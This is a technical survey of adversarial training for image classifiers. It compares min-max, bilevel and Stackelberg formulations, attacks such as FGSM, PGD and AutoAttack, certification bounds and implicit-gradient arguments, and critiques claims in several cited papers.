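# Bilevel Adversarial Training and Finite Adversarial-Correction Problems Compared

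## The robustness requirement that both formulations start from

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label. Neural networks do this accurately on ordinary images, but a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make them return a wrong label. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an example in which GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, changes its label for a photograph after each pixel is shifted by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

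One way to train a network without this weakness is to put an attacker inside the training procedure, and another is to correct the network on a finite list of known failures. Both start from the requirement that no small change to an input may alter a correct answer. This requirement is easy to write down but hard to impose, because it covers infinitely many inputs.

### Notation and ε-robustness

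Let w stand for the network's weights, meaning all the numbers that training can adjust. For an input x the network computes a score f_j(x; w) for each class j and returns the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class, the margin is

m(x, y; w) = f_y(x; w) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x; w),

which is positive when the network classifies x correctly. Ordinary training takes N labelled examples (x_n, y_n) and lowers the average of a loss ℓ over them. The usual choice of loss is the cross-entropy,

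ℓ(w; x, y) = log(1 + Σ over j ≠ y of exp(f_j(x; w) − f_y(x; w))).

It is never negative, and it shrinks towards zero as the correct class pulls ahead of the others.

The perturbation ball around x is B(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε}. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, so this ball is a box in which each pixel value can change by up to ε independently of the others. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ε is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps.

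Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, call a network ε-robust if no point in the ball of a correctly classified training example gets a different label from the example itself. A misclassified point inside such a ball is an adversarial point. With S for the set of correctly classified training examples, ε-robustness reads

m(x′, y_n; w) > 0 for every x′ in B(x_n) and every n in S.

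The definition is restricted to S because real networks rarely classify all their training data correctly. With this restriction, however, a network that returns the same label for every input is ε-robust for any ε, because its output never changes. Zhao and Kronqvist rule this out by fixing S in advance as the examples that an already trained network classifies correctly, and requiring the adjusted network to keep classifying them correctly. The definition still covers only training examples, so it guarantees nothing about new images.

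Finding weights that satisfy the requirement is a semi-infinite problem because there are finitely many unknowns (about 180,000 weights in the largest network that Zhao and Kronqvist used), but each ball contributes infinitely many constraints. Counting only valid digital images makes the number of constraints finite, but still far too large to list. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, each with up to 17 permitted settings at ε = 8/255, so one ball can contain about 10^3780 images.

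### Three ways to write the requirement

The line above is the first way, with a separate constraint for every point. The second puts one constraint on the worst point of each ball:

min over x′ in B(x_n) of m(x′, y_n; w) > 0, for every n in S.

The two forms are equivalent. If the smallest margin in the ball is positive, then all of them are. Conversely, suppose every point in the ball has a positive margin. The scores are continuous in x′ and the ball is closed and bounded, so some point attains the smallest margin, which is therefore positive. Verification software works with the second form. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) defines verification as solving this minimization and checking the sign of the answer.

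The infinity has not gone away, of course. It has moved into the minimization, and how much that helps depends on whether anyone can solve it. For a linear classifier anyone can. Take labels y = ±1 and a signed score y(w·x + b), where b is a constant. The most damaging perturbation moves each coordinate by the full ε in the direction that hurts, and this lowers the signed score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The whole ball then collapses into one explicit inequality,

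y(w·x + b) > ε‖w‖₁.

Deep networks have no such formula, and that is where the trouble starts.

The third way moves the worst case into the training loss:

min over w of (1/N) Σ over n of [ max over x′ in B(x_n) of ℓ(w; x′, y_n) ].

This is not equivalent to the other two, partly because it replaces the margin with the loss. If the cross-entropy at a point is below log 2, about 0.69, the exponentials in the formula sum to less than 1, so every wrong class scores below the correct one. So if the worst-case loss over a ball is below log 2, the ball contains no misclassified point. With more than two classes the converse fails, because a correctly classified point can have any loss up to the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.30 for ten classes.

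The point of highest loss need not be the point of lowest margin. Suppose there are three classes. At one point, both wrong classes trail the correct one by 0.1. At another, one wrong class leads the correct one by 0.1 and the other trails it by 5. The first point is correctly classified with a loss of 1.03, and the second is misclassified with a loss of 0.75, so an attacker that maximized the loss perfectly would choose the first point and miss the misclassification.

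The larger gap comes from the averaging, which is a weaker requirement than a constraint on every example because low losses on many examples can offset failure on a few. For example, two candidate networks might be compared on 100 examples in ten classes. Network A has a worst-case loss of 0.01 on 99 examples and 3 on the last, so its average is about 0.04. Network B has a worst-case loss of 0.5 on all of them. A does much better on the training objective, although it misclassifies a point in one of the balls and B misclassifies none.

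Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, rightly observe that a network whose average worst-case loss nearly vanishes is perfectly robust to the permitted perturbations. But the average must be very small to guarantee this. Since no loss is negative, an average below (log 2)/N ensures that each of the N examples has a loss below log 2. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average would have to be below about 0.00001.

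Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, rewrite the averaged objective by giving each example a variable t and minimizing the average of t, subject to ℓ(w; x′, y) ≤ t for essentially every x′ in the ball. The largest loss is at most t exactly when all the losses are, so the two problems are equivalent and the averaged problem is also semi-infinite. Unlike ε-robustness, it doesn't impose a hard requirement on each example, because t is free and the optimizer can increase it on a difficult example, which raises the average. Fixing t just below log 2 for every example in S restores the hard requirement in a slightly stricter form.

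An advantage of the soft version is that training can still lower the average loss when the hard constraints have no solution. Zhao and Kronqvist grant that the constraints may have none, because fine-tuning may be unable to produce an ε-robust network for a given architecture and data set.

### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

An attack is an algorithm that searches a ball for a misclassified point. Goodfellow and colleagues built the simplest one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), by treating the loss as linear in the input. A linear function over a box is largest at a corner, so the attack moves every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

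x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(w; x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method requires one gradient computation. It finds the true worst point for logistic regression, by the same reasoning as in the linear case above, but only approximates it for a deep network. Even so, with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, it raised the error rate of a maxout network (one type of neural network) to 89.4%.

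FGSM's designers wanted speed rather than the best possible attack, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, and Kurakin and colleagues soon improved on it by taking several smaller steps. That iterative version is essentially projected gradient descent, or PGD. From a current point x⁽ᵗ⁾ it computes

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(w; x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π projects back into the ball, which for the ℓ∞ norm just means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value. The search can begin at x or at a random point in the ball. A single step from x with α = ε is FGSM again.

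PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point, and sometimes it fails badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute these failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, so the network looks more robust even though it isn't.

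Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy and the other a margin-based loss that doesn't change when the network's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random using only the network's scores. An input counts as broken if any attack succeeds, so each attack runs only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. When Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models with deterministic outputs, they measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, adopted the suite as its standard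 test.

### Why attacks bound robustness from above and certificates from below

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a named attack. True robustness is the share whose entire ball contains no misclassified point, which nobody can compute exactly for networks of useful size. A successful attack finds a misclassified point, but a failed attack may have missed one, so robust accuracy can overstate true robustness but never understate it. The overstatement can be large. On one CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested, accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 40.22% under the full suite of attacks.

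A certificate approaches from the other side. A verifier computes a number that the smallest margin in the ball cannot fall below, for instance by tracking an interval that contains every value each neuron could take. If that number is positive, the whole ball is safe. If it is negative, the estimate may simply have been too pessimistic, and the question stays open. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with such a proof, can only understate the truth, so

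certified accuracy ≤ true robustness ≤ robust accuracy.

Melis and colleagues give the corresponding bounds for the loss, which run in the opposite order. The loss at the attack's point is at most the true worst-case loss, which is at most the loss computed from certified bounds. Training on PGD's points therefore minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and reducing that bound does not guarantee that the worst-case loss falls.

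How closely the two accuracies bound a network's true robust accuracy depends on the network. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) measured both on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods designed for certification. A network trained on interval bounds had a certified accuracy of 35.28% and an accuracy under attack of 35.48%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.2 percentage points. A network trained on points found by PGD scored about the same under attack, 35.93%, and was far better on unperturbed images (78.71% against 48.51%), but its certified accuracy was roughly zero. Mao and colleagues allowed the verifier 1,000 seconds per image, and it certified none of the first ten. The zero therefore reflects a failure to prove robustness within the time limit on very few images, and the network's true robust accuracy could lie almost anywhere below 35.93%.

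### Where the formulations come from

The mathematics of minimizing a worst-case loss is older than neural networks. Mądry and colleagues trace it through robust optimization back to the statistician Abraham Wald, and Robey and colleagues draw on semi-infinite optimization, the general theory of problems with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. Adversarial training began more as a practical remedy. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples, but each adversarial example required its own slow optimization. FGSM was fast enough to make the idea practical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each clean example and on its FGSM counterpart, recomputed the counterparts as the weights changed, and cut a maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. They already described the procedure as minimizing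 the worst-case error under an adversary. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues started from that description. They wrote down the averaged worst-case objective first, treated FGSM and PGD as approximate ways to solve its inner maximization, and trained with PGD, the stronger of the two.

Bilevel adversarial training nests one optimization problem inside another. An attacker selects points in response to the network's weights, and training chooses the weights that minimize the average loss at the points the attacker would select for them. Zhao and Kronqvist's adversary-correction problem is to find the smallest change to a trained network's weights that makes the network classify a given finite list of adversarial points correctly without raising the training loss.

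## Why training against an attacker is a bilevel problem

The averaged worst-case loss takes the maximum loss over each perturbation ball. Training needs a point that attains this maximum, because a network can compute a loss only on an actual input. That point depends on the weights, so it moves as training changes them. A bilevel problem makes this dependence explicit.

### The attacker's problem inside the defender's

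The dependence is easy to see for the linear classifier described earlier, where the most damaging perturbation is

δ*(w) = −ε y sign(w),

where sign acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose that y = 1, ε = 0.1 and w = (1, 0.5). The attacker subtracts 0.1 from both coordinates, which lowers the score by 0.15. Training then changes the weights to (1, −0.5). The old perturbation now lowers the score by only 0.05, but the attacker can add 0.1 to the second coordinate instead of subtracting it, and the score again drops by 0.15. A defender who kept testing the old point would see a threefold improvement where there was none.

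For a general network, let a(w; x + δ, y) be whatever quantity the attacker minimizes. The training problem is then

min over w of (1/N) Σ over n of ℓ(w; x_n + δ_n*(w), y_n),

where δ_n*(w) minimizes a(w; x_n + δ, y_n) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The first line is the upper level, which chooses the weights. The second is the lower level, which has a separate problem for each training example. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) writes adversarial training in this form and also requires the perturbed pixels to stay within their valid range.

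Now suppose the attacker's objective is the negative of the defender's, a = −ℓ. Minimizing a then maximizes ℓ, so the loss at δ_n*(w) is the largest in the ball, and the upper level minimizes the average worst-case loss, which is the min-max problem. The attacker picks the same points under any objective a that falls whenever ℓ rises. With two classes, for example, the cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(−m)), which rises as the margin m falls, so an attacker who minimizes the margin chooses the same points as one who maximizes the loss. With three or more classes, the two attackers can choose different points.

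### Why the two objectives may need to differ

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that the attacker and the defender should not share an objective. Both ultimately care about classification error, which is 1 at a misclassified input and 0 elsewhere. Gradient methods can't optimize this error because it is flat except where it jumps, so in practice both sides use a smooth loss instead. This substitution is sensible for the defender as long as the loss is an upper bound on the error, since pushing the loss towards zero forces the error down too. But it doesn't suit the attacker, because raising the upper bound need not raise the error.

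Their example shows how an attacker who maximizes cross-entropy can miss a point that the network misclassifies. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two points. At the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. At the second, it gives the correct class 0.49, one rival 0.51 and the others 0. The cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so it is 2.21 at the first point and 0.71 at the second. The attacker therefore chooses the first point, even though the network misclassifies only the second.

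(Strictly speaking, a loss of 0.71 is not an upper bound on an error of 1. Dividing the cross-entropy by log 2 repairs this, because every misclassified point has a loss of at least log 2. The second point then scores 1.03. The rescaling changes neither the best weights nor the best perturbations.)

The attacker can miss an error because cross-entropy sums contributions from all the incorrect classes, whereas an error depends only on the highest-scoring one. Nine incorrect classes that score slightly below the correct class add more to the sum than a single class that scores slightly above it.

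Robey and colleagues write that the highest loss in a ball can be arbitrarily large even though the network correctly classifies the point where it occurs. For the cross-entropy, this is possible only if the number of classes also grows, because the loss at a correctly classified point stays below the logarithm of that number, which is 2.30 for ten classes. Any point with a higher loss is certainly misclassified. With ten classes, a perfect loss-maximizing attacker can therefore miss errors only in balls where the highest loss is between 0.69 and 2.30. With a thousand classes, the upper end of that range rises to 6.91.

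Two hand-picked outputs don't show that a real classifier would produce both within one ball. Robey and colleagues therefore also work through a complete case, with two input coordinates and three classes whose scores are

f₁ = −x₂, f₂ = −x₁, f₃ = x₁.

The input is (0, −1), the correct class is the first, and the attacker can move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes the scores to 1 − δ₂, −δ₁ and δ₁, so the cross-entropy is

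log(1 + (exp(δ₁) + exp(−δ₁)) / exp(1 − δ₂)).

Moving sideways, along δ₁, raises the score of one incorrect class and lowers the other's, so the sum of exponentials grows only slowly. Moving upwards, along δ₂, lowers the correct class's score relative to both. The loss-maximizing attacker therefore spends the whole budget on the second coordinate and arrives at (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the network still classifies the input correctly. An attacker aiming only at the third class would split the budget equally between the coordinates and arrive at about (0.57, −0.43), where the correct class scores 0.43 and the third class 0.57. The network misclassifies this second point, but the loss there is 0.92, lower than the 0.97 at the first.

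The difference between the two attackers' results here depends on the ball being round. In the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.8, both attackers could change each coordinate by the full 0.8, and both would find an error. With other linear classifiers, their results can differ in an ℓ∞ ball too.

### The margin-maximizing attacker

The remedy is an attacker who looks for the largest lead that any wrong class can gain over the correct one:

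max over j ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of f_j(x + δ; w) − f_y(x + δ; w).

Robey and colleagues call the difference f_j − f_y the negative margin. Maximizing it is the same as minimizing the margin m, so verification software works on the same problem.

By their Proposition 1, any solution to this problem also solves the attacker's original problem of causing an error. The proof has two cases. If the largest lead is positive, some wrong class outscores the correct one at δ*, so x + δ* is misclassified. If the largest lead is negative, every wrong class scores below the correct one throughout the ball, so no perturbation causes an error and δ* is as good as any other. If the largest lead is exactly zero, two classes tie and the result depends on how the network breaks ties. The proof doesn't require a linear network or a smooth approximation to the error.

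For a fixed wrong class j, the lead is differentiable almost everywhere, so gradient methods apply. The resulting attack, BETA (best targeted attack), keeps one perturbation for each wrong class. At each step it increases that class's lead with a standard optimizer and projects the result back into the ball and the valid pixel range. After the last step it keeps the perturbation with the largest lead. With ten classes, it runs nine searches per image. The defender then computes the cross-entropy on the image with that perturbation added and takes an ordinary training step to reduce it. Since the attacker maximizes a lead and the defender minimizes a cross-entropy, one side's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss, which is what Robey and colleagues mean by a non-zero-sum game.

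Proposition 1 applies to an attacker who solves the maximization exactly, which BETA does not do. On a deep network, each of BETA's searches can stop at a local maximum, so BETA can miss an error that exists, just as PGD can.

How much does the defender gain from the change? According to Robey and colleagues, the usual min-max training "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of the trained classifier. That goes too far. Write e_n for the worst-case error of example n, which is 1 if its ball contains a misclassified point and 0 otherwise. If both attackers are exact, then

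e_n ≤ (loss at the margin attacker's point) / log 2 ≤ (highest loss in the ball) / log 2.

The first inequality holds because the margin attacker finds an error whenever there is one, and every error has a loss of at least log 2. The second holds because no point has a loss above the maximum. So the min-max objective is also an upper bound on worst-case error, but a looser one. In the linear example the two bounds are close, at 1.33 and 1.40. If the ten-class example described the two attackers' choices within one ball, the bounds would be 1.03 and 3.18.

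Two parts of the argument still hold. An attacker who maximizes the loss can overlook errors, which makes the attack an unreliable test of robustness, and a defender who trains on that attacker's points may spend effort on inputs that the network already classifies correctly. Experiments are needed to show whether either problem matters much, because neither attacker is exact in practice.

An appendix to the paper offers a smooth version, which replaces the largest lead with (1/μ) log Σ exp(μ(f_j − f_y)) for some constant μ. This is an upper bound on the largest lead and can exceed it by as much as log(K − 1)/μ, where K is the number of classes. Robey and colleagues describe it as a lower bound, which would make it safe for an attacker to maximize. But with μ = 1, two rivals that both trail by 0.1 produce a value of 0.59, although neither is ahead. This affects the algorithm less than one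 might expect, because it still searches for each wrong class separately and uses the smoothing only to weight the resulting perturbations in the training loss.

### When the attacker has several best responses

The attacker may have several best perturbations, although the notation δ*(w) suggests only one. In the linear example, the margin attacker could equally well have moved the first coordinate the other way and made the second class win.

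If two perturbations both maximize the loss in a min-max problem, the tie doesn't affect the objective, because the upper level uses only the maximum loss.

When the attacker and defender have different objectives, two perturbations can tie for the attacker but give the defender different losses. Suppose there are three classes and the attacker maximizes the largest amount by which a wrong class's logit exceeds the correct one's. Under one perturbation, one wrong class leads the correct one by 0.1 and the other trails it by 5. Under another, both wrong classes lead by 0.1. The attacker's objective is 0.1 in both cases, but the cross-entropy is 0.75 in the first and 1.17 in the second. If both perturbations are optimal for the attacker, the defender's loss at the attacker's best perturbation is not a single number, so the upper-level objective is not well defined.

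Someone has to decide how the attacker breaks ties. Let S(w) be the set of the attacker's best perturbations for the weights w. The optimistic version assumes that the attacker picks the one the defender would prefer:

min over w of [ min over δ in S(w) of ℓ(w; x + δ, y) ].

The pessimistic version assumes the opposite:

min over w of [ max over δ in S(w) of ℓ(w; x + δ, y) ].

The optimistic and pessimistic versions can lead to different choices of network. Suppose the attacker's tied best responses to network A give the defender losses of 0.2 and 2, while every best response to network B gives a loss of 0.8. The optimistic defender chooses A, and the pessimistic defender chooses B. The pessimistic version is the natural choice for security, since the defender can't count on the attacker to choose the less harmful of the tied responses.

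Robey and colleagues do not say which version they intend. Their bound on worst-case error holds for both, because if a ball contains an error, then all the perturbations tied for the largest lead are errors, and each has a loss of at least log 2. The choice can still affect which weights training produces.

### A pessimistic model of spam

*Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) applies the pessimistic version to text. The defender trains a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, on vectors that the language model BERT computes from messages. Some training messages are fixed. The attacker controls m others and can change their vectors after seeing the classifier.

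Earlier pessimistic models placed no limit on such changes, and Benfield and colleagues show why this is a problem using a fake security alert. Rewording the alert while keeping its meaning gets it past the filter and gives the attacker a loss of 0.869, but replacing it with random letters lowers the loss to 0.443. An unrestricted attacker would therefore prefer gibberish, which is no use to a real spammer. Benfield and colleagues prevent this by requiring a minimum cosine similarity between the new vector and the original, meaning the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The rewording scores 0.992 and the gibberish 0.735, so a threshold of 0.9 allows the rewording but excludes the gibberish.

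The attacker minimizes the logistic loss with the labels reversed, as if spam were legitimate mail and vice versa. Benfield and colleagues point out that this attacker can have many equally good responses, because the classifier depends on a vector x only through the weighted sum w·x. Changing x without changing w·x does not affect the attacker's loss.

Ties are harmless in this application because the defender's loss on a message, like the attacker's, depends only on w·x, so tied responses give the defender the same loss. For a message with a given label, one side's loss falls exactly when the other's rises. The attacker therefore picks the same vectors as an attacker who maximizes the defender's loss, and the model reduces to a min-max problem with a similarity constraint. The pessimistic formulation would matter if the attacker had goals other than raising the defender's loss, which the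 general model allows.

To train the classifier, Benfield and colleagues solve a system of equations that a locally optimal set of weights must satisfy under three assumptions:

- As the weights change slightly, the attacker has a most harmful best response close to the previous one (inner semicontinuity).
- The similarity constraints do not degenerate at that response (the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition). This holds for any threshold strictly between −1 and 1.
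- If the attacker settles for slightly less than the best, the set of acceptable responses grows at most in proportion (calmness).

The first of these presupposes that a best response exists, and with a cosine constraint alone it usually doesn't. Cosine similarity depends on a vector's direction but not its length. If some permitted direction makes w·x negative for a spam message, the attacker can keep lengthening the vector, bringing its loss closer to zero without reaching it. If every permitted direction makes w·x positive, the attacker does better by shrinking the vector towards zero, where the similarity is undefined. The attacker has a best response only when the smallest value of w·x over the permitted directions is exactly zero. Fixing the length of each vector would solve the problem. Without this, the solver stops when progress stalls, so it can return usable weights, but those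 weights don't necessarily solve the stated game.

Benfield and colleagues also say their model can handle non-convex constraints. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and optimization is usually easier over such sets. But their proof of non-convexity works only for negative similarity thresholds. At the thresholds in their experiments (0.9, 0.99 and 0.999), the permitted vectors form a convex cone.

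### Earlier Stackelberg models

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a move and the other (the follower) responds to it. The bilevel problem has this structure, with the defender as leader and the attacker as follower. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) modeled spam filtering as a Stackelberg game well before PGD training existed.

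They let the objectives differ for a practical reason. An email provider wants to catch spam without blocking legitimate mail, and a fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details. These goals conflict, but neither is the negative of the other, and designing a filter for the worst conceivable attacker may be too pessimistic. In their model, the attacker incurs a penalty for altering a message, proportional to the squared distance that its features move. A perturbation ball instead allows any move up to ε without penalty and forbids larger ones.

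Brückner and Scheffer write the result explicitly as a bilevel optimization problem, and in its pessimistic form: the learner minimizes the largest cost over all of the attacker's optimal responses. They then prove that under certain conditions the ties disappear. The classifier must be linear in the message's features φ(x), the attacker's loss must be a smooth convex function of the classifier's score, and every possible feature vector must correspond to some message. Adding the squared distance to a convex loss makes the attacker's cost strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimizer in feature space. That minimizer is

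φ(x) + τw,

for some number τ that depends on the message and the weights. The attacker moves straight along w because a move in any other direction costs distance without changing the score. Brückner and Scheffer can then replace the whole lower level with one equation per message for τ. None of this carries over directly to images, where the attacker faces a non-convex loss and a hard limit on each pixel.

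The order of moves also matters. In an earlier model, *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009), the two sides move simultaneously. That suits an attacker who knows nothing about the filter, but a spammer who can send test messages soon learns something about it. Other researchers let the attacker commit first. The learner then only has to solve an ordinary training problem on the altered data, and Brückner and Scheffer object that this is hardly an adversarial problem any more. The adversarial-correction problem is close to this last arrangement, because its adversarial points are already listed when the weights change and do not move afterwards.

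Brückner and Scheffer defined the bilevel problem, stated conditions for solving it and proved a theorem about its solution eleven years before Zhang and colleagues introduced a training method called Fast-BAT in 2022. Zhang and colleagues described their paper as, to the best of their knowledge, the first to make a rigorous connection between adversarial defence and bilevel optimization, which is wrong as worded. Brückner and Scheffer also cite older minimax models, including one by El Ghaoui and colleagues that minimizes the worst-case loss over boxes around the training inputs, which is essentially the min-max problem. *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, a method for labelling linked objects that also predates Fast-BAT, treats learning as a bilevel Stackelberg game against an attacker who alters the test data. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2021 Stackelberg formulation by Zuo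 and colleagues, but distinguish it from their own because it aimed at better generalization in language tasks, not at robust image classifiers.

A narrower claim is more plausible. Zhang and colleagues derive how the attacker's response changes with a deep network's weights (the implicit gradient) when there are hard limits on how much the attacker can change each pixel. The 2011 theorem avoids such limits by assuming an unrestricted feature space.

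Robey and colleagues go further and deny that Fast-BAT's formulation is strictly bilevel. Fast-BAT replaces the attacker's objective with a linear approximation around a starting perturbation z, plus a penalty on the squared distance from z. This gives the attacker a unique best response, but z is drawn at random, so the weights alone don't determine the attacker's problem. The objection applies only to that approximation, not to the general form in the same paper. It is also easy to answer, because the attacker's best response in any of these formulations already depends on which training example is drawn, and z can count as part of that random draw.

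## How a training step accounts for the attacker's response

Changing a network's weights affects the loss on an attacked image in two ways. The new weights give a different loss at the old perturbation, and they may also lead the attacker to choose a new perturbation. Most adversarial training computes only the first effect. Omitting the second usually doesn't change the gradient if the attacker exactly maximizes the defender's loss, but it can move the weights in the wrong direction if the attacker and defender have different objectives.

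### The two terms of the derivative

Take one training example and write ℓ(w, δ) as shorthand for ℓ(w; x + δ, y). Suppose that the attacker's best perturbation δ*(w) is unique and changes smoothly with the weights. The chain rule then gives

d/dw ℓ(w, δ*(w)) = ∇_w ℓ(w, δ*) + Jᵀ ∇_δ ℓ(w, δ*).

The first term, the direct term, treats the perturbation as a constant. In the second term, J is the implicit gradient, the matrix of derivatives of δ* with respect to the weights, with a row for each pixel value and a column for each weight. This term combines the effect of the weights on each pixel's perturbation with the effect of that perturbation on the loss.

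PreActResNet-18, a common test network for CIFAR-10, has 11,172,170 weights in the version that Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026) trained in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so J has about 34 billion entries for every training image. Practical methods therefore either drop the second term or compute it without storing J.

### Danskin's theorem

When the attacker maximizes exactly the loss that the defender minimizes, the second term is zero. To see why, change the weights slightly in some direction h and let the attacker respond with δ*(w + th), where t is a small number. The ball does not depend on the weights, so this response was already available at the old weights, where it can't have beaten δ*(w). The quantity ℓ(w, δ*(w + th)) is therefore highest at t = 0, and its derivative there is zero:

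(J h) · ∇_δ ℓ(w, δ*) = 0.

Since h can be any direction, Jᵀ ∇_δ ℓ must be zero.

The reason differs from pixel to pixel. If a pixel's best perturbation lies strictly inside its limits, the loss has zero slope there, so moving the pixel slightly makes no difference. If the perturbation is at a limit and the loss would keep rising beyond that limit, a small change in the weights leaves the pixel where it is.

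A one-dimensional example shows both cases. Let the loss be wδ − δ²/2, with |δ| ≤ 1. At w = 0.5 the attacker chooses δ* = 0.5, where the slope in δ, w − δ, is zero. At w = 2 the loss would be largest at δ = 2, but the limit on δ makes the attacker choose δ* = 1. The slope there is 1, but δ* stays at 1 when w changes slightly. In both cases the full derivative with respect to w equals the direct term, which is δ*.

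Danskin's theorem (1967) gives a more general result, without assuming that δ* is unique or differentiable. Let φ(w) be the highest loss in the ball and S(w) the set of perturbations that attain it. If the ball is closed and bounded, and ℓ and ∇_w ℓ are continuous in w and δ together, then the slope of φ in any direction h is

φ′(w; h) = max over δ in S(w) of h · ∇_w ℓ(w, δ).

If S(w) contains only one perturbation, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the direct term at that perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) uses the theorem this way to justify the usual training procedure, which finds the worst perturbation, holds it fixed and takes a gradient step on the weights.

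### Do constraints keep the second term alive?

Zhang and colleagues disagree, though they accept that the second term vanishes when the objectives are exactly opposed and the attacker is unconstrained, because the loss then has zero slope at its maximum. When the attacker is limited to a perturbation ball, the slope there need not be zero, so they conclude that the second term "cannot be omitted in general".

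The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because J can cancel whatever slope remains. Two equations in the proof of their own Proposition 1 show that it does. Let B₀ be the matrix that picks out the limits the perturbation has reached, and let μ be the corresponding multipliers, which measure how strongly each limit holds the attacker back. The two equations are

∇_δ a + B₀ᵀ μ = 0 and Jᵀ B₀ᵀ = 0,

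where a is the objective that the attacker minimizes. The second says that a pixel at its limit does not respond to the weights. If a = −ℓ, the first gives ∇_δ ℓ = B₀ᵀ μ, so Jᵀ ∇_δ ℓ = Jᵀ B₀ᵀ μ = 0.

The term remains in Fast-BAT because that method linearizes the attacker's objective and adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖δ − z‖² for moving away from the starting point z. The attacker no longer maximizes ℓ, so its objective is not exactly opposed to the defender's, even if a = −ℓ.

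In the one-dimensional example with z = 0 and λ = 2, the approximate attacker at w = 0.5 chooses δ = w/2 = 0.25, which is halfway to the true maximum. The loss still has a slope of 0.25 with respect to δ there, and δ changes by half as much as w, so the second term is 0.125. Adding the direct term of 0.25 gives 0.375, which matches the derivative of the resulting loss, 3w²/8. If the constraint is tightened to |δ| ≤ 0.2, the attacker reaches the limit, δ no longer changes with w, and the second term disappears. This is the opposite of the effect that Zhang and colleagues describe for the constraint.

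### When the objectives differ

With different objectives, the second term can be as large as the first. Let the attacker maximize wδ − δ²/2 as before, so that δ* = w inside the ball, while the defender minimizes (1 − wδ)². At w = 0.5, the direct term is

−2δ(1 − wδ) = −2 × 0.5 × 0.75 = −0.75.

The second term is −2w(1 − wδ) times the derivative of δ*, which is 1, so it contributes another −0.75. The full derivative is −1.5. Substituting δ* = w into the defender's loss gives the same result, because the loss becomes (1 − w²)², whose derivative is −4w(1 − w²) = −1.5.

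A defender who used only the direct term would still correctly increase w, and could make up the difference with a larger step. But the direct term doesn't always have the same sign as the full derivative. Suppose the attacker instead maximizes (1 − 2w)δ − δ²/2, so that δ* = 1 − 2w. At w = 0.3, the attacker chooses δ = 0.4 and the direct term is −0.70, so the defender increases w. The attacker responds by lowering δ twice as fast as before, which contributes +1.06 to the derivative. The full derivative is +0.35, so increasing w raises the defender's loss.

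Robey and colleagues train against a margin-maximizing attack, and their weight update treats the attack's perturbation as fixed. For a linear classifier and an ℓ∞ ball, this leaves nothing out, because every pixel with a nonzero weight is at its limit and stays there after a small weight change. In a deep network, some pixels may stop inside their limits, and the update then omits their response to the weight change.

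### Tied perturbations and the false corollary

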